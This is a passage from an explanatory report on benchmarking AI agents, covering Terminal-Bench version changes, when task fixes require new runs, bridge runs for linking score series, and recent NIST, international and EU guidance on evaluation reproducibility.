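| Third | Documentation, or fixing the version of a software package | Reuse the old results |

This is why Terminal-Bench went from version 3.0 to 4.0, although it had mainly repaired or removed tasks and changed task limits. Each task also has its own version number, so a leaderboard can move to a new release by rerunning only the tasks where the agent's environment changed. Regrading works only if the harness saved the agent's work and the grader runs in a separate container.

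The rule saves a lot of money, but it relies on maintainers to judge correctly which changes are harmless. Under the rule, pinning a package's version requires no new runs, yet it could alter how an agent's solution behaves. Repeating a few runs on the affected tasks would test that judgement. Mixing old and new runs also assumes that the provider hasn't changed the model between them.

To compare scores across versions, Zhu and colleagues recommend bridge runs, in which the maintainers run several agents on both versions, using the same tasks where possible. If all the scores shift by about the same amount and the agents keep the same ranking, the two versions can form one linked series. Otherwise, the maintainers should treat them as separate benchmarks. The 2.1 audit was in effect a bridge run with 19 agents. One score rose by 12 points while two fell, so adding a constant to a 2.0 score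 does not convert it into a 2.1 score.

### Official guidance

Government guidance on these questions is recent and voluntary. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft about running language models through automated benchmarks. In the announcement, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the institute acknowledges that consistent practices are only beginning to emerge. A final version does not appear to be out yet. A companion document from February 2026 covers the statistics. In it, NIST applies models that often measure uncertainty more precisely than current techniques to the results of 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. The institute's newest draft, which it announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is about a different subject, how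 much AI improves what people can do. ("SI" is the US government's current term for AI.)

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science based its July 2026 guidance on the NIST draft. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The guidance's principles for designing a procedure are comparability, resemblance to real use, and control of costs. When software grades the answers, the network wants evaluators to check a representative sample of the grades against human judgement. The guidance leaves most questions about agents, such as how to design scaffolds, to other documents.

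The network also points to a stronger requirement in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to show internal validity, external validity (whether the results hold in real conditions) and reproducibility. To make an evaluation reproducible, a developer has to tell another team which settings to copy and how closely. A ruggedness test is a direct way to find this out.
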